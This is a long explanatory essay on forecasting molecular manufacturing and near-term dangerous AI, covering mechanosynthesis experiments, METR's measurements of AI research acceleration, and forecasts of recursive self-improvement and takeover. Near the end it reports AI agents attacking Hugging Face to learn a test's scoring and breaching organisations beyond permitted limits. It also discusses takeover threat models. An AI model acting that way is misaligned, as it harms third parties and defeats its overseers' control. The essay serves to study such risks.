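Snodin thought that most of the money aimed at molecular manufacturing was going to two scanning-probe projects, one of them at the Canadian Bank Note Company. He doubted this was the best approach, but suggested that if the technology proved much easier to develop than it looked, the most likely reason might be surprisingly quick progress along this hard route. In 2026 the Canadian project, now called CBN Nano Technologies, published two preprints that report such progress. The company wants to sell atomically precise three-dimensional manufacturing and has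 received some funding from the Canadian government, so there is now at least one focused programme.

Its method is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine moves the reacting parts into position and makes them bond. Chemists usually put compounds together in conditions where they react and assemble themselves into the product (Posch, *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, 2026). Cowie, Deimert and colleagues carried out mechanosynthesis with pairs of carbon atoms (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026).

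CBN reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Tall molecules on a silicon wafer take the place of the needle, while a silicon chip with a flat tip moves above them and serves as the building site. Each molecule is a small cage on three legs, with a germanium atom at the top that holds a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The researchers place each pair in four steps at 4 kelvin (−269 °C).

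1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-covered surface, which exposes two reactive silicon atoms.
2. Away from the building site, they raise the voltage to knock the iodine off a molecule, which leaves its carbon pair ready to react.
3. They set the voltage to zero and push the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper on each attempt and taking an image after each one, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
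4. They pull the chip away. The bond between germanium and carbon breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip and settles across the two exposed sites.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team repeated it with a fresh molecule each time, placing nine pairs of atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of the first to make a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. In a longer sequence that ended with two such chains side by side, each stage succeeded between 84 and 97% of the time. Smalley had doubted that pushing molecules together would often produce the desired reaction. It does for this reaction, but a general manufacturing system would need many others.

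The companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, shows how much the success rate depends on the surface and the molecule. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out instead. The team therefore designed a second molecule to remove silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. The team also used the second molecule to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

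The company's own staff wrote both papers and have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the underlying data are not public. Even so, the experiments go further than IBM's, which moved loosely attached xenon atoms. CBN's researchers chose where a strong chemical bond would form, made it by mechanical force, and then built on the result.

The soft route has advanced most in design. Biochemists have become much better at designing proteins since the 1980s, and David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing it by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts proteins' shapes. Researchers can also make moving parts from DNA. In 2018 a group in Munich built a nanoscale DNA arm and swung it with electric fields. But building with an arm is harder than moving it, and Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet used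 protein machinery to put building blocks into chosen positions.

### The steps still missing

Drexler's next step along the soft route would be a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* describes a head that molecular motors, controlled by light, would move in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover chosen sites on a surface, and building blocks in the surrounding liquid would attach there. It would be too flexible to position small molecules, so engineers would have to use it to build stiffer machines.

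Later machines would take over the jobs of the solvent, which carries molecules to where they are needed and tumbles them into every possible orientation without any machinery. Drexler would first control the molecules' position mechanically and leave their orientation to random motion, then gradually remove the solvent. He admitted that he had not written much about this transition, and Jones doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones.

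The hard route starts with stiff materials, but it is extremely far from making anything large. *Nanosystems* proposed devices that perform more than a million operations a second, in factories that assemble a kilogram in under 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A factory would need about five million billion devices, each placing a million atoms a second, to place them one at a time in 10,000 seconds. CBN's largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and the team took an image each time it moved the chip slightly forward.

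Between that pattern and a nanofactory lie several problems that nobody has solved:

- **Accuracy.** If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a nine-step pattern comes out right about 54% of the time and a hundred-step pattern about once in a thousand. For an even chance of completing a million steps, the error rate would have to be below one in 1.4 million. Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step, which is a primitive form of correction.
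- **A larger set of reactions.** The experiments move carbon pairs, silicon and hydrogen. Solid parts would need reactions that work on corners, edges and layers already built, and do not disturb the neighbouring atoms.
- **Tools that reload.** Each molecule delivers its carbon once, after which the operators move to a new one. A factory would need to recharge its tools quickly and remove waste.
- **Machines built by machines.** Nobody has used mechanosynthesis to make a free-standing moving part, let alone a device that makes the next part.
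- **Assembly at large scale.** Enormous numbers of devices would have to run in parallel, stay cool, and pass their products to larger machines that join them together.

Some of these problems may get easier once others are solved. A molecular arm that could make another arm would help with both speed and numbers. But the first chemical steps, like DeGrado's protein, are weak evidence of how long a whole factory will take.

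### How AI could shorten the wait

AI could design molecules and machines, simulate how they behave, and run the experiments. Much of the preparatory work that Drexler listed in 2015 can be done without a nanofactory: a design language for molecular machines, quantum-chemical models of their reactions, and a catalogue of parts. An AI system able to do skilled research could start on this work immediately and produce more designs than any human team.

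AI already helps operate the microscopes. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, assigns each one to a target site, and plans its path. The system learns the best settings by trial and error and corrects for drift. It needed much less human input than usual to build an extended lattice whose electrons behave as they do in graphene. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported another AI system that manipulates single molecules, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The lattice system slides finished molecules across a surface, which is easier than building a solid out of them, but similar automation would also help with mechanosynthesis.

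In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a general argument for a much larger effect. They expect AI to match human researchers and then multiply the world's research effort, enough to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, which they call a technology explosion. They include nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that advanced AI might bring.

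Their model links the growth rate of technology, *g*, to the amount of research effort, *S*, and the level of technology already reached, *A*:

*g* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of about 21.5, then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty. Together, the jump and ten years of that growth multiply research effort by about 620. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches human effort, a total factor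 of about ten million.

AI researchers are less sure of such an acceleration. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct.

### Thinking faster than the laboratory

The model treats research as thinking alone and leaves out laboratory work. Moriarty's group at Nottingham has used scanning probes for more than two decades, and *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of its work. One set of force measurements over a few molecules took 29 hours to collect. Faster thinking would not have shortened that time, but a better instrument or a better choice of what to measure might have.

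Suppose the remaining work would take human researchers 100 years, with 70 spent on design and analysis and 30 on building equipment and running experiments. If AI makes only the design and analysis a thousand times faster, the work still takes just over 30 years. If AI also makes the physical work three times faster, through automation and more equipment, the total falls to about 10. These figures are invented, but they show that as design and analysis speed up, the total time soon depends mostly on the speed of the physical work.

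In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this objection by arguing that AI could design far more informative experiments, analyse every result in great detail, reuse old data, and replace many experiments with simulations. There would also be strong incentives to build more laboratories and staff them with robots. They allow for the physical limits by raising the required increase in research effort tenfold, which is a guess, but their projected increase is still far larger. In a footnote, they consider a harsher model in which additional researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. Even a ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case no longer seems clear under this model.

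They also reply that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine did not advance at all. That defends their claim about average progress, but molecular manufacturing could still be among the fields left behind.

The dispute is therefore largely about how far simulation can replace experiments. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has imagined a superintelligent AI that works out the design almost entirely in advance. It emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, which form a first factory that builds tiny diamond-like replicators. In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the research behind such claims and found it very thin, with nothing close to a working machine. Titotal also argued that no amount of intelligence removes the need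 for experiments. The computation needed to solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly rises so steeply with the number of particles that chemists have to use approximations, and only experiments show where these go wrong.

CBN's results have made part of that criticism out of date, since the experimental record is no longer so thin. They give mixed evidence on how reliable simulation is. When the chip pulls away from the molecule, either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond can break. A simple calculation by Cowie and colleagues gave the two bonds nearly equal strengths, 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, which slightly favoured breaking the silicon bond, the wrong outcome. In the laboratory, the germanium bond nearly always broke first, as the team needed. A fuller simulation of the motion does reproduce the transfer. Blue and colleagues also chose a stronger bond for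 their second molecule because calculation suggested that it would favour silicon removal, and it did.

The Nottingham group's microscope images showed bright lines between molecules, just where hydrogen bonds should be. Using quantum calculations, the group attributed the lines to electrons that shifted as the probe approached. Other researchers then showed that a much simpler model, in which the probe's tip bends as it scans, could explain nearly all of the effect. A powerful AI might have spotted the mistake sooner, but it would still have needed the images.

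AlphaFold is the best precedent for replacing laboratory work with computation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken experimenters 80 years. But AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Mechanosynthesis has no such archive (the main results of Cowie and colleagues cover 351 attempts at a handful of reactions), so an AI would have to begin by collecting data. Yudkowsky's scenario seems unlikely for this reason, but a fast programme with well-equipped automated laboratories is much harder to rule out.

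### When the date depends on AI

Hanson's estimate can be combined with an acceleration. Counted from 2013, his 63 and 243 years end in 2076 and 2256. Suppose that AI takes over the research in 2030, a date chosen only for illustration, and that it makes progress towards molecular manufacturing *k* times faster from then on. If the work would otherwise have finished in year *N*, it now finishes in

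2030 + (*N* − 2030) / *k*.

| Speed after 2030 | If 30% was done by 2013 | If 10% was done by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2076 | 2256 |
| 3 times faster | 2045 | 2105 |
| 10 times faster | 2035 | 2053 |

All these dates assume that the technology is possible. With a tenfold acceleration, the 180-year gap between Hanson's two figures shrinks to 18 years, and the date of AI's arrival matters much more. If AI takes over in 2040 instead, both dates in the bottom row move back by nine years. A forecast of molecular manufacturing therefore depends on a forecast of AI and, as a separate uncertainty, on how long the laboratory work would take afterwards.

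Snodin's calculation changes in the same way. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is 80% and his other two guesses stay the same, the chance that nanotechnology follows it by 2040 rises from 3% to 16%. His 40% guess should probably rise too if AI arrives early, because more years would remain for the laboratory work.

Molecular manufacturing could also bring AI forward. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that it might cut the power needed for computing by a factor of about a million, which would make AI much cheaper to develop and run. But the laboratory work has so far to go that molecular manufacturing now looks much less likely to come first.

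If AI does come first, safeguards against its dangers will be needed first, and safeguards against molecular manufacturing will need to be ready by the time the factories arrive. That might be decades later or only a few years later. The experts who thought a surprise unlikely in 2015 were judging a field in which people did the research. An observer today would also have to watch how much of the research AI systems are doing and how many automated laboratories they can use.

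## What reasons are there to expect dangerous AI within a few years?

Forecasters who expect dangerous AI by 2027 or 2028 start from measurements of how fast AI systems are improving, and assume the improvement will continue or speed up. Until recently the main measurement was METR's time horizon. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models had begun to improve, and within days some forecasters moved their dates earlier.

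### METR's time horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives an AI system a large set of tasks, mainly in software, and compares its results with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. Systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *P*(*t*) is the chance that an AI system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The AI system may finish such a task in much less time than *h*.

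METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With both figures, the formula gives a *b* of about 0.58, and on that curve the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes. So a model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours is still far from being able to take over five-hour jobs.

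The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put it at 4.2 months in May 2026, using METR's 80% horizon. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours then, the three rates lead to these dates:

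| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| About 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Even at the slowest rate, the horizon reaches a working year before 2030. But the table assumes that the trend continues, and nobody knows what horizon would make a system dangerous. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real research work than such extrapolations predict.

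METR's tasks have also become too easy to show whether the trend is continuing. To find the point where a system fails half the time, the test needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. When the system succeeds at nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This was already a problem with Opus 4.5. The upper limit of its estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. By May 2026, METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Adding harder tasks is expensive because someone has to design jobs that take days or weeks, and skilled people have to spend that long doing them.

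The AI Futures Project had been using the time horizon to forecast its Automated Coder milestone. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues replaced the time horizon with coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers at AI companies work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This method needs good data on how much AI speeds up work inside the companies, and outsiders had mostly lacked that data.

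### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine such data, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied benchmark scores (results on standard tests) for released and unreleased models, and figures on computing power, staffing and code. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November.

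The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

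The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how analysts treat the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer models Anthropic had not released. Three of these newer models finished training between July and October.

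The index could also mislead in either direction. METR warns that it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the rate in those years, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had at times understated how fast the models' real-world effects were growing.

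METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used to train models. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

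Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the model Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

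METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop progress within 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and much of its analysis of bottlenecks, the parts that matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.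 He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may appeal to investors. However, the company had publicly claimed less acceleration than METR found. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

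The assessment covers only one company. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, collects similar but vaguer claims from Google's leaders. Two of these, from October 2026, include no measurements: co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors to expect further acceleration over the next year.

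### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

The day after the assessment was published, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to double the overall rate of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She starts from effective compute, a measure of overall capability. It is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add, so the growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Let *s* be the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms. To double the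 total, algorithmic progress must become

1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. This is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable estimate and widens it to 2 to 3, because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her next step concerns the researchers. To find better algorithms they need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which the two inputs are equally important:

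rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½.

If experiment compute continues on its past trend, the effective labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

Finally, Cotra allows for diminishing returns, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power roughly made up for the rising difficulty. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster, and since hiring has not sped up enough, AI has to supply the rest. She thinks that after several months at this pace, the necessary increase may be about tenfold. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because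 a large team loses time to coordination.

Each step depends on assumptions that could be wrong:

- **The index tracks effective compute.** If scores on easily checked tasks have risen faster than general capability, overall progress has less than doubled.
- **AI caused the acceleration.** If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress due to AI is about 1.7 times the old rate. The same steps then require 4.2 to 5.8 times the labour, before diminishing returns.
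- **Experiment compute has kept to its old trend.** METR ruled out faster growth of training compute, which is a different thing. If experiment compute has doubled relative to its trend, the range of 4 to 9 falls to between 2 and 4.5. Tadepalli, whose objections belong mainly to the case for a longer wait, thinks such growth likely.
- **Labour and experiments matter equally.** If the exponent on labour is 0.7, the range becomes 2.7 to 4.8. If it is 0.3, the range is 10 to 39.
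- **Ideas are getting harder to find at about the old rate.** Cotra's move from 4–9 to about 10 is a judgement, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls, but the polls are very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, made a separate estimate from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using several economic models, and assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed with him. His figure is a lower bound for an earlier period, so it is consistent with Cotra's but does not confirm it.

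Her calculation bears on a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress reaches this threshold when it is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

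### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

The most alarming forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement. Cotra says that naively extrapolating this feedback loop leads to extreme superintelligence within a year.

The feedback loop keeps accelerating if the labour added by each improvement grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next one. If the next doubling of effective compute takes three months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 13 months. If each later doubling instead takes 5% more time, ten take about 38 months. Small differences between successive doublings therefore lead to very different timelines, and a single year of accelerated progress gives Anthropic little evidence about which one it is on.

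On Cotra's assumptions, algorithms supplied half of earlier progress, so doubling the rate of progress requires them to improve three times as fast, which takes 9 times the old amount of labour. Quadrupling the rate requires algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. Both figures are before diminishing returns. From where Anthropic may be now, reaching the higher figure would mean increasing labour more than fivefold. That would take less than a year if the gains from AI kept doubling every few months, as the staff polls suggest, but could take much longer if the polls reflect enthusiasm more than output.

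METR saw neither strong diminishing returns nor clear bottlenecks, so it concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it does not predict this.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the AI Futures Project, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought such a researcher was likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their largest single reason was METR's assessment. They calculated that it implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the group's April 2025 scenario.

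The date comes from several methods, some of which extrapolate the growth of research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI research taste | July or September 2027, depending on whether the method allows for uncertain parameters | Automation adds no further acceleration |
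| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially and the self-reports are accurate |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Automation adds no further acceleration |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the capabilities index | December 2027, or July 2027 | Self-reports are accurate, or else automation was negligible a year ago |
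| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| The group's own model, restricted to futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The model still works in such futures |

The first row is the simplest reason to expect an early date, because the method gives 2027 even if AI only keeps improving at its recent pace, without runaway feedback. The last row gives an earlier date because the model includes further automation and usually assumes that research taste was already higher in September 2026. That date moves later when the group also requires the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May, since this rules out many of the fastest futures.

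These methods agree partly because they use the same data. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or its employees' reports, so an error in those sources would shift several dates at once. Only the labour-uplift method gives a date after 2027, though the group thinks that method's assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious.

The result in the last row has a further weakness. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. To get the new date, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. The forecast therefore comes from a small fraction of the simulations, in a model that had just missed something important. The group looked for the cause of the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

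When an observation is so unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. There is reason to blame the model, since others had also expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But METR's own range starts at 1.3, and a true figure near 1.3 would have surprised people much less.

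Members of the group gave chances of between 35 and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Reaching that level takes more than a superhuman AI researcher, because expertise in AI research has to carry over to medicine, law, military planning and all other desk work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about that later transition.

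Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, which is later than the new forecasts. Although this is a target rather than a forecast, it shows that the company is working to a schedule of less than two years.

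### Christiano's forecasts of a takeover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has made the most drastic near-term forecast. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the idea of an overthrow by May 2027 an outlier, and says that even people who fear such extreme risks mostly think they are a few years away.

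Christiano set out his views in three days of lectures and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz, he expects very rapid progress very soon on the current course, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz presents these forecasts as a response to METR's assessment. Christiano also thinks alignment and security are too poor for what is coming, so he has joined the calls for a pause.

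Neither statement gives a probability. "Reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 30%, and a "potential" takeover is not necessarily the most likely outcome. The statements also describe different events. A disaster that kills many people could come from criminals or a state using AI as a weapon, whereas a takeover requires AI systems to gain power for themselves.

A takeover within a year would require AI research to keep accelerating and its gains to extend well beyond that field. The resulting systems would also need aims that conflict with human control, and enough access to act on them before people could intervene. METR's assessment supports continued acceleration. On gains beyond AI research, Cotra says that systems emerging from the feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict, but this is a judgement about systems nobody has built.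 The strongest evidence on the remaining conditions is that companies do not yet know how to align such systems, which makes conflicting aims possible but does not show how likely they are.

These forecasters are also less independent than their number suggests. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. She and Christiano are married, which Mother Jones mentions to show how small this community is. They are well informed, but their agreement should count for less than if they had reached their forecasts separately.

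### Hazards that companies have already declared

Some dangerous capabilities already exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm. Under its April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*). It reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

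By then, AI agents had carried out real attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These agents exceeded their permitted limits and harmed real companies, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. But people discovered and stopped the attacks, so the attacks are weak evidence that any system could soon hold on to power against opposition.

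Companies also assess how much their models can contribute to AI research. Anthropic concluded in August that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

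OpenAI's framework has a similar category for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that, for several months in a row, a generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). According to the blog therandomarchivist, a document OpenAI published with the model on 17 November classifies it as High in self-improvement. If the blog is right, OpenAI considers the model a substantial help to its researchers, but has not declared that AI can do the research without them.

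## What reasons are there to expect a longer wait for dangerous AI?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps, finish research tasks without help. In October their success rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. These rates are low for systems that might soon take over AI research, but they are rising quickly. How long the wait will be depends on how well this progress carries over to difficult work and on what might slow it down.

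### Performance on tests and at real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared records of this kind with the curves that forecasters extrapolate. He estimated the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google's AI and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

Naam estimated what tests imply using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gave a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

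Exponential growth would close even a large gap fairly soon. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it times are skilled programmers but may not know the field of a given task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If specialists were ten times faster, OpenAI's agents would be only about seven months behind the estimate from tests.

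Naam replies that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the curves predict. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula to the rates for the two task lengths, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
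| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam, while the 50% row is close to METR's trend. The agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but may have become only slightly more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because the fit uses no data on tasks shorter than two hours. Both rows could also be misleading. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

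Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he considers generative AI's main weakness. How much this matters depends on how easily people can check the results. A laboratory can run ten agents and keep the best answer if an automatic test shows which attempts worked, but if a failed experiment looks like a successful one, somebody has to check the work by hand, which takes up much of the time saved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that appears complete can contain serious mistakes.

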